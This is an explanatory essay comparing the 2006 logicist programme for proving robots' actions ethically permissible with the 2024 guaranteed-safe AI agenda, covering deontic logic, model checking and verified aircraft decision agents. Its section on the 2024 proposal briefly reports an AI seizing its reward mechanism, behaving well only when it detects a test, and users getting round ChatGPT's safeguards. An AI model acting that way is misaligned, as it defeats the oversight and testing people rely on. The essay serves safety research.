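# From provable robot ethics to guaranteed-safe AI: what carried over and what changed

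## The two programmes and the terms they use

Provable robot ethics and guaranteed-safe AI are two research programmes, nearly twenty years apart, whose members want mathematical proof that a machine will stay within limits people have set. In the 2000s and 2010s, logicians and computer scientists working on provable robot ethics sought machine-checked proofs that a robot's actions, or the program that selects them, comply with an ethical code (a set of principles and rules that human overseers choose). Guaranteed-safe AI (GS AI), which dates from 2024, is a family of approaches that attach a quantitative safety guarantee to an AI system using a world model (a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world), a safety specification (a formal statement of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier (a procedure that establishes whether, or with what probability, the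 system satisfies the specification if the world model is right).

### The 2006 proposal

An early general statement of provable robot ethics came from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006), Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello asked how people can ensure that robots always behave ethically, how they can know this ahead of time from reasons in plain English, and how they can know that the particular ethical code they picked will constrain the robots. They proposed that a robot should act only when there is a proof that the action is "ethically permissible in a human-selected deontic logic", a formal logic with operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. They were arguing against the computer scientist Bill Joy, whose 2000 *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" they cited for the view that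 people simply can't ensure that robots behave ethically.

In the slides for his talk *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, Bringsjord (2006) warned that robots were coming to the battlefield, hospitals and law enforcement, and that if they behave immorally, "we are killed, or worse".

The case for proof is that testing alone does not justify trusting a program, because one that has passed every test so far could still fail disastrously later. A proof that the program will behave correctly rules out such a failure, provided the proof's premises are true. In the slides, Bringsjord called logic "our only hope". In the paper, he and his colleagues wrote more cautiously that they could see no other approach, but that one might exist.

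### The 2024 proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) addresses a larger danger: that AI systems more intelligent than people might permanently disempower humanity or wipe it out. It briefly gives three reasons for concern. First, a complex task in an open-ended setting needs a formal statement of the goal, and such statements tend not to match exactly what the designer meant. Second, greater intelligence is a substantial advantage in any conflict of interests. Third, a system may fail to adopt even a correctly specified goal. For instance, it may seize the mechanism that issues its reward instead of earning the reward as its designers intended. The paper also lists nearer harms, including disinformation, unfair automated decisions and mass surveillance.

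Dalrymple and colleagues share Bringsjord's distrust of testing, but for newer reasons. ChatGPT went through several months of detailed evaluation, and users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. A capable system might also detect features peculiar to the test environment and behave well only there. This problem is worse than the one in the 2006 paper, where past trials are an incomplete sample of the robot's behaviour, because the sample itself may be misleading. They still want to keep testing in a portfolio of methods, as one of those that take less effort.

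"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grew out of the international AI safety summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Four of the paper's eventual authors attended: Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute in Quebec, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Max Tegmark of MIT and David "davidad" Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds research. Russell had already written about "provably beneficial" AI, and Tegmark, with Steve Omohundro, about "provably safe systems". Dalrymple and Bengio published their own agendas early in 2024. In the acknowledgements, the four thank the UK AI Safety Institute for the summit, where they gained "common knowledge" of how similar their agendas were, and they call this "a key causal factor" in the paper's creation. The paper uses the term GS AI for the approach these agendas have in common.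 It counts seven existing agendas as central examples and offers a common definition and taxonomy for them.

### Dates and funders

- 2005: Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord published "Toward ethical robots via mechanized deontic logic" among the papers of a machine-ethics symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence.
- May 2006: Bringsjord and colleagues set out the general method, with a grant from the US Air Force's research laboratory at Rome, New York.
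- November 2023: the Bletchley summit.
- Early 2024: ARIA published the founding thesis of its Safeguarded AI programme, and work began in the middle of the year.
- May 2024: Dalrymple and colleagues defined GS AI. They revised the paper in July.
- November 2025: ARIA (2025) explained in an interview why it had dropped a planned machine-learning phase. It now expected many of the capabilities that phase was to develop to arrive soon by default.
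- May 2026: Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, restated the programme's aims. She confirmed the move of £18m from machine learning to mathematical tools, and judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers (components that let an AI system's output take effect only after a verifier has approved it) less likely than before.
- September 2026: a new ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding round opened, with a cut-off of 31 October.

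Between 2006 and 2023, the US Office of Naval Research funded a joint project of Tufts, Brown and Rensselaer on robots with moral competence. Its programme officer was Paul Bello, the third author of the 2006 paper. Rensselaer's example of the problem is a robot medic that is carrying urgent medication to a field hospital when it comes upon a Marine with a fractured femur. Stopping to help would delay the medication. The Marine may bleed to death without traction, but traction will cause him intense pain. Bringsjord planned to put every decision through a very fast ethical check in a simple logic, and to start slower reasoning in richer, purpose-built logics whenever the check showed a need for it. He argued that no finite set of rules written in advance could cover every situation in war, so the robot had to be able to do the deeper reasoning on board.

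Both grants for the early work came from American military research offices. The funding for guaranteed-safe AI is British and civilian, through ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, which has a budget of £59m. The 2024 paper acknowledges no grant, but two of its co-authors connect it to ARIA. Dalrymple launched the programme and is now its technical advisor, and Nora Ammann directs it.

### What the documents show about descent

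Although the two programmes have similar aims, the 2024 paper cites no work by Bringsjord or Arkoudas. It also cites nothing by John Horty, the philosopher whose deontic logic the 2006 paper adopts; Ronald Arkin, who designed an "ethical governor" for military robots; Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, who verified robots' decision programs; or Alan Winfield, who built robots that simulate the consequences of their actions. A lack of interest in older work can't explain these omissions, since the paper cites a 1993 survey on verifying expert systems and a good deal of earlier work.

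The two groups cite a few of the same sources but use them differently. Bringsjord and colleagues take the three laws from Isaac Asimov's robot stories as a sample ethical code that someone might formalise, while Dalrymple and colleagues list his 1942 story among early warnings about powerful machines. The 2006 paper cites Joy's essay to refute its prediction, and the 2024 paper cites it as another warning. The 2006 reference list also includes two works by people who later co-wrote the 2024 paper: Russell's AI textbook with Peter Norvig, and an article by Joseph Halpern and others on the effectiveness of logic in computer science. These are general works that almost any logic-minded AI researcher of the time might have cited.

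Dalrymple and colleagues do not claim that their three-part design is new. They suggest that the first system with separate components for world-modelling, specification and verification was the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1961. Bringsjord and colleagues also draw on Newell and Simon, using a theorem from their earlier Logic Theorist to show what a machine proof looks like. There is no record of influence between the two programmes in the documents reviewed here, though influence can occur without citation. A comparison therefore has to focus on what the programmes assume, above all that people can state in a formal language what is acceptable and that a machine can then establish compliance.

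### Basic concepts

A formal language has a fixed alphabet and a fixed grammar, so that a program can tell whether a string of symbols is a well-formed statement. In one of the small examples of Bringsjord and colleagues, the statement Loves(mary, tom) means that Mary loves Tom. An axiom is a statement that the reasoner takes as given. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule of the logic. Their example shows that Tom loves Mary, and in direct form it has four lines:

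1. Loves(mary, tom). Axiom.
2. For all x and y, if Loves(x, y) then Loves(y, x). Axiom.
3. If Loves(mary, tom) then Loves(tom, mary). From line 2, with Mary for x and Tom for y.
4. Loves(tom, mary). From lines 1 and 3, by the rule that "P" and "if P then Q" together give "Q".

The proof is valid, but line 2 is false of actual people, because people sometimes love others who don't love them back. A proof guarantees its conclusion only if its axioms are true, and it does not show that they are. Much of the dispute over both programmes is about axioms like line 2.

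A theorem prover is a program that searches for a proof of a given statement. The Logic Theorist, for example, proved in 1956 that if p implies q, then not-q implies not-p. In first-order logic, the logic of the Tom and Mary example, a prover may run forever when no proof exists, and no program can decide every case. A proof checker has the easier task of confirming that each step of a finished proof, such as the four lines above, follows the rules, which always takes a finite time. Dalrymple and colleagues compare searching for a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, and checking a proof to verifying that it is a needle. They put the size of a checker at a few hundred lines of code. If the checker is sound, it will reject a bad proof whatever its origin, so nobody needs to trust the prover, which can be a huge and erratic neural network.

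Deontic operators let a formal language express what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted. Write g for "the patient gets pain medication" and O for "it ought to be that". Then O(g) makes the medication obligatory, and O(not-g) forbids it. The medication is permitted when it is not forbidden, that is, when not-O(not-g) holds. Standard deontic logic has an axiom that a thing and its opposite are never both obligatory, so O(g) implies not-O(not-g). If the hospital's code contains O(g), applying this axiom proves in one step that the medication is permitted. The proof takes O(g) as given, and it is up to the people who wrote the code to judge whether O(g) belongs there.

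In model checking, the user supplies a formal model of a system, with its possible states and the steps between them, and a property that should always hold. The program then checks the property in every state the system can reach. For example, a drip may be running or stopped, and a nurse's authorisation may be present or absent, which makes four states. The drip starts out stopped and unauthorised, it can start only with authorisation, and the nurse can withdraw authorisation at any time. The property is that the drip never runs unauthorised. A model checker finds a violation in three steps: the nurse authorises the drip, the drip starts, and the nurse withdraws authorisation. A tester might never have tried that order of events. If the designer changes the model so that withdrawal also stops the drip, the system can reach only three of the four states, and the property holds in all of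 them. In the repaired model, the drip stops at the instant of withdrawal, but a real pump may take a second or two.

A policy is the rule by which a system's next action depends on what it has observed. "Start the drip if the nurse has authorised it and the last dose was at least four hours ago" is a policy, and it needs a memory as well as a current reading. Dalrymple and colleagues define the notion as a function

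π : (O × A)* × O → Δ(A),

where O is now the set of possible observations, A is the set of actions, the asterisk stands for a sequence of any finite length, and Δ(A) is the set of probability distributions over actions. In words, the whole history of observations and actions, together with the latest observation, fixes how probable each next action is. The drip rule is a simple case in which one action always has probability 1.

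A programmer can write such a policy by hand. The policy can also be a learned model, such as a neural network, in which a training procedure adjusts many numerical parameters until the outputs match a record of nurses' past decisions. (In "model checking" and "world model", "model" instead means a description of something else.) The network is a policy by the same definition, and the same requirement can apply to it, but no line of its code states the four-hour interval. Its outputs may keep to the interval always, or only for patients like those in the record. A theorem prover could reason directly from the "if" in the written rule, but for the network it has only arithmetic over the parameters to work with.

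## Proving that a robot's action is permitted: the 2006 hospital example

The 2006 method relies on hand-written rules. Bringsjord and colleagues describe the method without tying it to a particular logic or piece of software, then apply it to two robots in an imaginary intensive-care unit set in 2020.

### From an ethical code to a proof

The method has six steps:

1. Human overseers choose an ethical code. It can be utilitarian, Kantian or a matter of divine command, and it can mix theories, for example a utilitarian rule for doses of painkillers and a duty-based rule for mercy killing. It also contains specific rules from ethicists who know the setting, such as which medical procedures are forbidden in which circumstances.
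2. Logicians translate the code from English into a formal logic.
3. They add an "ethics-free ontology", a vocabulary for the non-ethical things that the code mentions (patients, medication, moments of time), with general truths about them. One such truth is that if Tuesday is later than Monday and Wednesday is later than Tuesday, then Wednesday is later than Monday.
4. They add facts about the place where the robot works, such as the hospital's floor plan.
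5. For every meaningful action the robot performs, there must be a proof from all these statements that the action is at least permissible.
6. If the automatic search gives no verdict, the robot stops and a team of people settles the question. They use an interactive reasoning system, in which a person can call on theorem provers and on model finders (programs that look for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion false).

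In his slides, Bringsjord says people are needed because machines are "such dim reasoners". For the same reason, he and his colleagues want proofs in natural deduction, where the reasoner supposes something and works out what follows, as mathematicians do. Many provers instead use resolution, which produces proofs that are nearly unreadable for anyone but a specialist.

The proofs are meant to establish that robots take only permissible actions and that they perform all the relevant actions that are obligatory for them, "subject to ties and conflicts among available actions". Without the second condition, a robot that never moved might count as ethically correct. That condition also makes step 6 less safe than it looks. Stopping to consult people is a sensible default when a robot is about to do something drastic, but a robot that has a duty to bring a drug on time breaks that duty by stopping.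 Bringsjord and colleagues do not say who looks after the patient in the meantime.

They limit the method to situations where ethicists and computer scientists can express the governing principles in clear English. They strongly recommend that nobody deploy robots in life-or-death situations where that isn't possible.

### The logic of "seeing to it"

Standard deontic logic can express that a patient ought to get pain medication, but not whose job it is to give it. A code for robots has to assign duties, so Bringsjord and colleagues use John Horty's logic, in which obligations belong to agents. In *Agency and obligation* (1996), Horty defined what an agent ought to do by ranking the agent's options with an ordering adapted from decision theory. He argued that this works better than reading "the agent ought to do it" as "it ought to be that the agent does it". The 2006 paper uses the version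 in his 2001 book, which has two operators that standard deontic logic lacks.

**Δ[a] P** means that agent *a* sees to it that P. At any moment an agent has a choice of actions, each of which leaves only some futures open. The agent sees to it that P if P holds in every future its chosen action leaves open.

**⊙[a] P** means that agent *a* ought to see to it that P. Every possible future has a value. One action dominates another if it leads to futures at least as valuable whatever the other agents do, and the reverse is not true. An action is optimal if no other available action dominates it. ⊙[a] P holds if every optimal action guarantees P.

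*Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (Shea-Blymyer, 2021) gives a small example with one agent. One of the agent's actions leaves two futures open, each worth 10, and P holds in both. Its other action leaves four futures open, none worth more than 9, and P fails in one of them. The agent therefore ought to see to it that P. If it takes the worse action and P turns out to be true anyway, the agent has not seen to it that P.

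At a later moment in the same example, two actions are optimal but guarantee nothing relevant in common, so the agent has no obligation. This is one way to understand the "ties" in the 2006 conditions. The "conflicts" are harder to interpret, because an agent's obligations in this logic are always consistent with one another. As Shea-Blymyer points out, the logic can't properly express a true moral dilemma.

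*Utilitarian Deontic Logic* (Murakami, 2004) supplied axioms for a simplified version of Horty's logic. The slides for a later talk, *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel* (Murakami, 2007), report that the axioms are complete (every formula that is true in all models has a proof) and that the logic is decidable (a program can always determine in finite time whether a formula is a theorem). Decidability is an advantage over first-order logic. The completeness proof also showed that any consistent formula has a finite model in which every value is 0 or 1. The logic can therefore be used to distinguish the best options from the rest, but not the second best from the worst.

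Murakami did not think the logic fixed much that was wrong with older ones. The 2004 paper concludes that it is essentially the same as standard deontic logic and has the same paradoxes. In one of these, Ross's paradox, the duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it.

### Two robots in intensive care

Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support and should come off it gradually as her strength returns. Robot R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but in extreme pain, and whose pain medication is very costly. Bringsjord and colleagues consider two actions, both of them deliberately unsavoury:

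- *term*: R1 ends H1's life support without human authorisation, so that her organs can go to five people who will otherwise die fairly soon.
- *delay*: R2 holds back H2's medication to save money for a hospital that is short of it.

There are four candidate codes. The symbol ¬ means "not", and the letter O now names a code.

- **J**, a harsh utilitarian code for R1: J → ⊙[R1] term. If J is in force, R1 ought to end H1's life support.
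- **O**, a common-sense code for R2: O → ⊙[R2] ¬delay. If O is in force, R2 ought to see to it that the medication is not late.
- **J\***, which extends J to the other robot: J\* → J, and J\* → ⊙[R2] delay.
- **O\***, which extends O in the same way: O\* → O, and O\* → ⊙[R1] ¬term.

What the two robots do together leads to one of four outcomes, which Bringsjord and colleagues grade with plus and minus signs.

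| | R2 gives the medication on time | R2 delays the medication |
|---|---|---|
| R1 keeps life support on | (+!!), the best | (−), bad |
| R1 ends life support | (−!), quite bad | (−!!), the worst |

Each cell stands for a formula. The best outcome, for example, is (Δ[R1] ¬term and Δ[R2] ¬delay) → (+!!).

One more premise connects what the robots ought to do with what they do. Bringsjord and colleagues call an obligation stringent if the agent ought to see to it that it has the obligation, and they assume that the robots meet every stringent obligation. For either robot r, and any P:

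⊙[r](⊙[r] P) → Δ[r] P

They then take each code in turn, suppose that it is in force, and ask whether a proof of (+!!) exists. The answer is no for J, O and J\*, and yes for O\*. The derivation for O\* runs as follows:

1. O\* is in force. Supposition.
2. O is in force. From line 1 and the definition of O\*.
3. ⊙[R2] ¬delay. From line 2 and the definition of O.
4. ⊙[R1] ¬term. From line 1 and the definition of O\*.
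5. Δ[R2] ¬delay and Δ[R1] ¬term. From lines 3 and 4, by the premise about stringent obligations.
6. (+!!). From line 5 and the formula for the best outcome.

Bringsjord and colleagues conclude that the best outcome is possible only under O\*, and that under O\* neither robot can perform a misdeed. "Only" is too strong, because a "no" means that the premises do not guarantee (+!!), and they may still allow it. Under O, R1 has no instructions. It may end the life support, and this possibility is enough to block the proof, but it may also leave the machine alone, and then both patients do well.

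### Compliance is a premise

The derivation up to line 4 is about what the robots ought to do, while line 5 is about what they do. The step from line 4 to line 5 relies only on the assumption that the robots comply, which Murakami's slides on the example list as the "key assumption". The example therefore proves that robots that do what O\* requires will produce the best outcome, but not that R1 and R2 are such robots. That depends on their software, sensors and motors.

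Line 5 also has a gap, because the assumption applies to doubled obligations, of the form ⊙[r](⊙[r] P), and the codes contain only single ones. Bringsjord and colleagues invite readers to check the example by encoding the operators as plain functions in a first-order theorem prover. A reader who encoded only the printed premises would get "no" for all four codes.

The full logic fills the gap because whether ⊙[r] P holds depends on which actions are optimal at that moment, and this is the same in every future still open. If ⊙[r] P is true, it is true in every future that an optimal action leaves open, so ⊙[r](⊙[r] P) is also true. The converse holds too, so single and doubled obligations are equivalent. The 2006 paper gives the example of a meeting, where you may have a duty to arrive on time or a more demanding duty to see to it that you have that duty. In Horty's logic these two duties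 are equivalent, so the assumption about stringent obligations amounts to saying that the robots do everything they ought to do.

Bringsjord and colleagues suggest, roughly, that the assumption could be proved as a theorem of the logic. They leave "the provability of the stringency of obligations" to human overseers with an interactive system, and add that the formula has the same form as a well-known theorem of modal logic, that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. But the formula has that form only if the outer ⊙ is read as "possibly" and the inner ⊙ as "necessarily", although they are the same operator.

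A counterexample shows that the formula is not a theorem. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) describes two cyclists, Jade and Kai, riding towards each other on a British road. Jade ought to keep left, and she can, but she chooses to ride on the right. This case is consistent with the logic. Her obligation and the doubled obligation both hold, but she does not see to it that she keeps left, so the formula is false.

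The logic allows for Jade's behaviour by design. Shea-Blymyer explains that it must be possible to break norms, as when a self-driving car with failed brakes runs a stop sign. A logic of necessity can't represent this, because whatever is necessary always happens, so logicians developed deontic logic. When Bringsjord and colleagues add the compliance premise, they give up the ability to represent violations by their two robots.

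This matters if something breaks. Suppose O\* is in force and R2's pump jams, making H2's medication late. If someone adds this to the facts about the ward, the theory implies both that R2 sees to it that the medication is on time and that R2 does not. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, including that R1 may end H1's life support. A robot that acted on whatever it could prove would therefore be most dangerous just after a fault. Bringsjord and colleagues see a related problem with people, admitting that their two conditions don't cover situations in which someone has already broken an obligation. They illustrate the difficulty with Chisholm's paradox, about a surgeon who fails to operate.

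### Permission and the choice of code

The method requires a proof that each action is permissible, but none of the four queries is for such a proof. The results of permissibility queries would be easy to work out from the rule that an action is permissible if there is no obligation to refrain from it.

| Code in force | What the robots do, if they comply | Is there a proof of (+!!)? | Is there a proof that R1 may end life support? |
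|---|---|---|---|
| J | R1 ends life support; R2 has no instructions | No | Yes |
| O | R2 gives the medication on time; R1 has no instructions | No | No |
| J\* | R1 ends life support; R2 delays the medication | No | Yes |
| O\* | R1 keeps life support on; R2 gives the medication on time | Yes | No, and there is a proof that it may not |

The ethical code J obliges R1 to kill its patient. Whatever is obligatory is permissible, so the proof that R1 may kill the patient takes one step. R1 would still meet both of the 2006 conditions. Bringsjord and colleagues accept that the guarantee is only as good as the code, and they leave the choice of code to people.

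The result for O is more favourable to the method than the published example suggests. O does not forbid R1 to end H1's life support, but if R1 may act only with a proof that the action is permitted, it has no such proof here and would have to stop and ask. The proof requirement would keep H1 alive even under a code written without her in mind. I think this is the best feature of the 2006 proposal, and the worked example leaves it out.

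The example does show a way to choose between ethical codes by assuming each one in turn and keeping the one that guarantees the best outcome.

That adds a standard, the grading of outcomes, that belongs to none of the four codes. Bringsjord and colleagues use signs instead of numbers to avoid suggesting that they measure outcomes in a utilitarian way. But the result depends entirely on the grades, however anyone arrives at them, and the paper gives no argument for them. The description of the outcome (−!) mentions H1's death and H2's relief but leaves out the five people who would receive H1's organs, whom a supporter of J would put first.

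The code that the procedure selects depends on the grades. Suppose the overseers count the five lives and think it best for R1 to end life support while R2 gives the medication on time. None of the four codes requires both actions, so every query returns "no". If the overseers also value the hospital's savings above H2's relief, the procedure selects J\*.

Horty's definition of obligation makes the problem sharper because it derives duties from the values of outcomes. With the published grades, R1 does better by keeping life support on whether or not R2 delays the medication: (+!!) is better than (−!), and (−) is better than (−!!). Keeping it on is R1's only optimal action, so R1 ought to do it. By the same reasoning, R2 ought to give the medication on time. These are the two duties in O\*, and they follow from the grades without any ethical code, so whoever graded the outcomes had already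 chosen O\*.

It is also unclear who chooses the code. The paper describes the codes as candidates for the robots to select, but elsewhere it expresses the hope that human overseers will have required O\*. In Murakami's summary, the system picks the code that produces a desirable outcome. If so, the overseers' real instruction to the system is the grading, and they should examine it as carefully as any code. Overseers could avoid this difficulty by settling on a code first and using the queries only to check their drafting. The "no" for O would then show them that they had written no rule for R1.

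### What came after the example

The published version of the paper states that Bringsjord and colleagues had "successfully implemented and demonstrated" the approach. That implementation, described in the 2005 symposium paper, encoded a natural-deduction system for Horty's logic in Athena, a programming environment for proofs. An earlier implementation of the general method used a logic of knowledge instead of a deontic one.

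Lyon and van Berkel call the Athena work an important first step because it let a machine verify proofs in Horty's logic. They say it did not ensure that the search for a proof always stops, construct explicit proofs automatically, or explain why a search has failed. The hospital example needs more than a proof checker, because three of its four answers are "no". A failed search establishes a "no" only if the search was exhaustive. Otherwise someone has to produce a situation in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails, such as the one under O where R1 ends life support.

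Lyon and van Berkel published a procedure that does this in 2024. Given any formula of the logic, their algorithm stops with either a proof or a counter-model. They apply it to three tasks: working out an agent's duties from a set of norms and facts, checking whether a proposed action complies with them, and checking whether the agent can still fulfil all its duties together. The compliance check is close to what the 2006 method required before every action. Because it tests the action against the norms, it doesn't need to assume that the agent obeys them.

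Speed is a separate difficulty. Lyon and van Berkel cite a result that deciding formulas about the choices of several agents is NEXPTIME-complete, even when the formulas contain no obligations. In the worst case, the time a program needs grows at least exponentially with the length of the formula. They concede that logical methods may not be the best choice when an agent has to decide fast. Bringsjord and colleagues were more hopeful. Their example has nine premises, counting the compliance assumption, but they expected provers to cope with realistic theories of up to four million formulas.

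The example also contains no patients' records, passage of time or floor plan, so it doesn't use the ontology and domain facts of steps 3 and 4. *Term* and *delay* are bare symbols. In a footnote, Bringsjord and colleagues explain that even Asimov's First Law, under which a robot may not harm a human being or let one come to harm through inaction, needs a more expressive logic. They sketch a formula for it: for every robot x, every human y and every state of affairs p, if p is injurious to y, then x ought to see to it that p does not happen.

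If the richer logic keeps a central theorem of Horty's, that an agent can do whatever it ought to do, then that formula implies that every robot can prevent every injury to every human being. A single injury that some robot could not have prevented would contradict the code.

The Rensselaer group later developed a richer language, the deontic cognitive event calculus, which can express beliefs and events as well as duties, and used versions of it to model false beliefs and weakness of will. The Navy-funded project with Tufts and Brown also aimed to do more than prove that a robot's actions were permitted. Its leader, Matthias Scheutz of Tufts, explained in RPI's *Teaching Robots Right From Wrong* that a morally competent robot would be able to learn a society's laws and conventions, reason with them, act on them and discuss them. In the lecture *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, Bringsjord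 and Giancola (2019) still argued for logic on the grounds that agents that are powerful, autonomous and intelligent all at once are dangerous.

The plan in 2006 was for every proof to come with an explanation in ordinary English, so that overseers could understand exactly what the robot was doing. Progress toward this has been slow. The publication list of the Rensselaer group's RAIR Lab (2022) includes a 2022 paper by Giancola and Bringsjord, "Toward Generating Natural-Language Explanations of Modal Logic Proofs".

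## Checking the robot's decision program before it runs

Under the 2006 method, a robot that cannot find a proof stops and waits for people to settle the question. An unmanned aircraft whose brakes fail on the runway can't stop, and every course open to it may damage something or hurt someone. For such cases, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, checked the program that chooses the aircraft's actions, to prove in advance that it always picks the least bad plan available. They had presented a prototype in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* at a 2013 robotics conference.

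Bringsjord and colleagues wanted a new proof for each action. Designers can instead check the decision program once, at design time, covering every choice it could make from any of the inputs they consider. The robot then needs no theorem prover on board, and a slow check doesn't delay anyone's medication. If the check fails, the designers get a counterexample to study. The drawback is that they must work out beforehand what kinds of input the program can receive.

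### Belief-desire-intention agents

Many autonomous machines have a layered design. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) describe an unmanned aircraft in which an autopilot controls the flight continuously, while a separate program makes the key choices, such as picking a new destination or responding to a fault. They write this program as a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Its beliefs are stored statements, possibly incomplete or wrong, about itself and its surroundings. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing.

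A programmer also gives the agent a library of plans. Each plan has a trigger, a guard (conditions that the agent's beliefs must meet) and a body (a list of steps). The prototype's plan for avoiding a collision looks like this:

- Trigger: the agent acquires the goal of avoiding a collision.
- Guard: it believes that the aircraft is in its avoidance phase, and it has no avoidance route yet.
- Body: request a route that turns right, fly it, and wait to see whether it works.

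The right turn comes from the Rules of the Air, the regulations pilots follow. Dennis and colleagues assume that all the ordinary plans are ethical and that someone has already verified them against these rules. Ethical reasoning starts only when the agent has no plan for a goal or has tried its plans without success. The agent then requests new plans from an external planner, which labels each one with the ethical principles it risks violating. The agent picks the best plan it hasn't yet tried.

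### How the agent ranks bad plans

The agent's ethical code is a finite, ranked set of principles. Dennis and Fisher (2024) restate the 2016 definitions in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. A principle Eφ means that the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow not-φ. The principles have a total order, so for any two, either one is worse to violate or they are equally bad. The sample code for the aircraft ranks harm to people first, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft itself and damage to property.

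These general principles become more specific in each phase of flight. Moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. The designers therefore write a separate ranked list for each phase.

To compare two plans, the agent counts the violations at the highest rank, which is the most serious, and prefers the plan with fewer. If the counts are equal, it moves down a rank and counts again. In one of the 2013 cases, the aircraft is low on fuel and the planner offers three places to land.

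| Principle at risk (rank) | Field with power lines | Field with people | Empty public road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with people (5) | | × | |
| Damage to critical infrastructure (4) | × | | × |
| Collision with objects on the ground (3) | × | | |
| Breach of the 500-foot low-flying rule (2) | × | × | × |
| Damage to the aircraft itself (1) | × | | |

The field with people is ruled out at rank 5. The other two sites tie at rank 4, but the power lines make the other field worse than the road at rank 3, so the aircraft lands on the road.

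The 2006 method would require a proof that the road landing is permissible. Dennis and colleagues let the agent break a principle when every alternative is worse. All the principles stay in force, so the agent still has guidance after breaking one. The two conditions in the 2006 paper did not cover an agent that had already broken a principle.

The ranking is also crude because no number of lower-ranked violations can outweigh a single higher-ranked one. The agent ignores the degree of a violation too, so a remote chance of brushing against one person counts the same as a near-certainty of hitting ten. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) addresses part of this problem with a planning method that handles several moral theories and uncertain outcomes. It applies the method to deciding whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it.

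### The intruder case

Another of the 2013 cases came, like the rest, from discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. The unmanned aircraft is cruising when another aircraft approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming. The agent has no other lawful plan, so it asks the planner, which returns three:

- Turn left, which breaks the right-turn rule (rank 2).
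- Return to base, which risks a collision with an aircraft (4).
- Make an emergency landing, which breaks the 500-foot rule (2) and risks collisions with objects on the ground (3) and with an aircraft (4).

The agent turns left, and the intruder matches the turn. The agent then returns to base, which works.

To cover other possible courses of events, Dennis and colleagues let the intruder appear or vanish at any point, so that each plan might succeed or fail. They kept the three plans and their labels fixed. Their tool, Agent Java PathFinder, is a model checker that explores the runs of the actual program instead of a separate model of it. When an outside event could go either way, the tool follows one branch, then goes back and follows the other.

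They checked four properties, one for each principle. If φ₄ is the principle against colliding with aircraft, its property is

□(B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate([φ₄])),

where □ means "always" and B means "the agent believes". In words, whenever the agent has selected a plan that risks hitting an aircraft, every plan it has not yet tried also risks hitting one. The other three formulas have longer lists. For example, the agent may break the right-turn rule if every untried plan violates at least one of the four principles. All four properties held. Each check explored 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds on an iMac with 4 GB of memory.

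Checking these formulas would reveal the error in an agent that returned to base before trying the left turn, because the left turn is not labelled with a risk of hitting an aircraft. The check would miss an agent that made the emergency landing before returning to base, because both of those plans risk hitting an aircraft and all four formulas are therefore true in either order. Yet the landing violates two further principles and ranks worse.

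Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always chooses the best option. Their 2016 article reports this full result, that the agent executes, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan".

*Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis's slides for a 2021 talk, describes two more ways to vary the inputs. One uses anonymous plans and tries every combination of principles they might violate. This is more general than the intruder check, but the number of cases grows quickly. With four principles, each plan has 16 possible combinations of violations, so three plans have 4,096. The other fixes the consequences of each plan and varies which plans are available. It confirmed that the aircraft lands on a road only when there is no empty field. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield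 used the same model checker on a version of Winfield's consequence-engine robots.

### What a successful check establishes

If the full check succeeds, then for every input explored, the agent never chooses a plan that it ranks below another available plan, given its beliefs about those plans. The available plans are only those the agent already had or the planner proposed.

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) use two formulas to express the limits of such a guarantee. A traditional safety proof aims to establish □¬bad, that nothing bad ever happens. They replace this with □B¬bad, that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. This lets them check the program without modelling the physical world. They argue that a detailed model would contain many assumptions about how the world behaves, which people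 relying on the proof might never see.

The agent's beliefs can still be false. When the brakes fail in the runway case, a left turn risks damaging the aircraft (rank 1) and the runway lights (rank 2). A right turn risks damaging the aircraft (rank 1) and hitting a member of the airport staff (rank 3). Going straight on risks hitting a manned aircraft (rank 4), so the agent turns left. But if the planner overlooks the staff member, the right turn appears to risk only damage to the aircraft. The agent then prefers it to the left turn and steers towards a person. The verified property still holds, because the agent has chosen the best plan according to its beliefs.

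The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the planner, which in the prototype was a stand-in with hard-coded answers for each case. Such simplifications are common in the field. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) found that the case studies it surveyed either used very simple methods to turn evidence into logical statements or had an oracle supply the statements.

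The ranking can also be wrong. In the 2013 paper, the code listing for the runway case gives the four ranks in reverse, making a collision with a manned aircraft the least serious violation. This is presumably a misprint, since the agent turns left in the text. An agent that correctly followed the printed ranks would go straight on towards the other aircraft. A check would catch the mistake if whoever wrote the property used the intended ranks, but not if they copied the ranks from the program.

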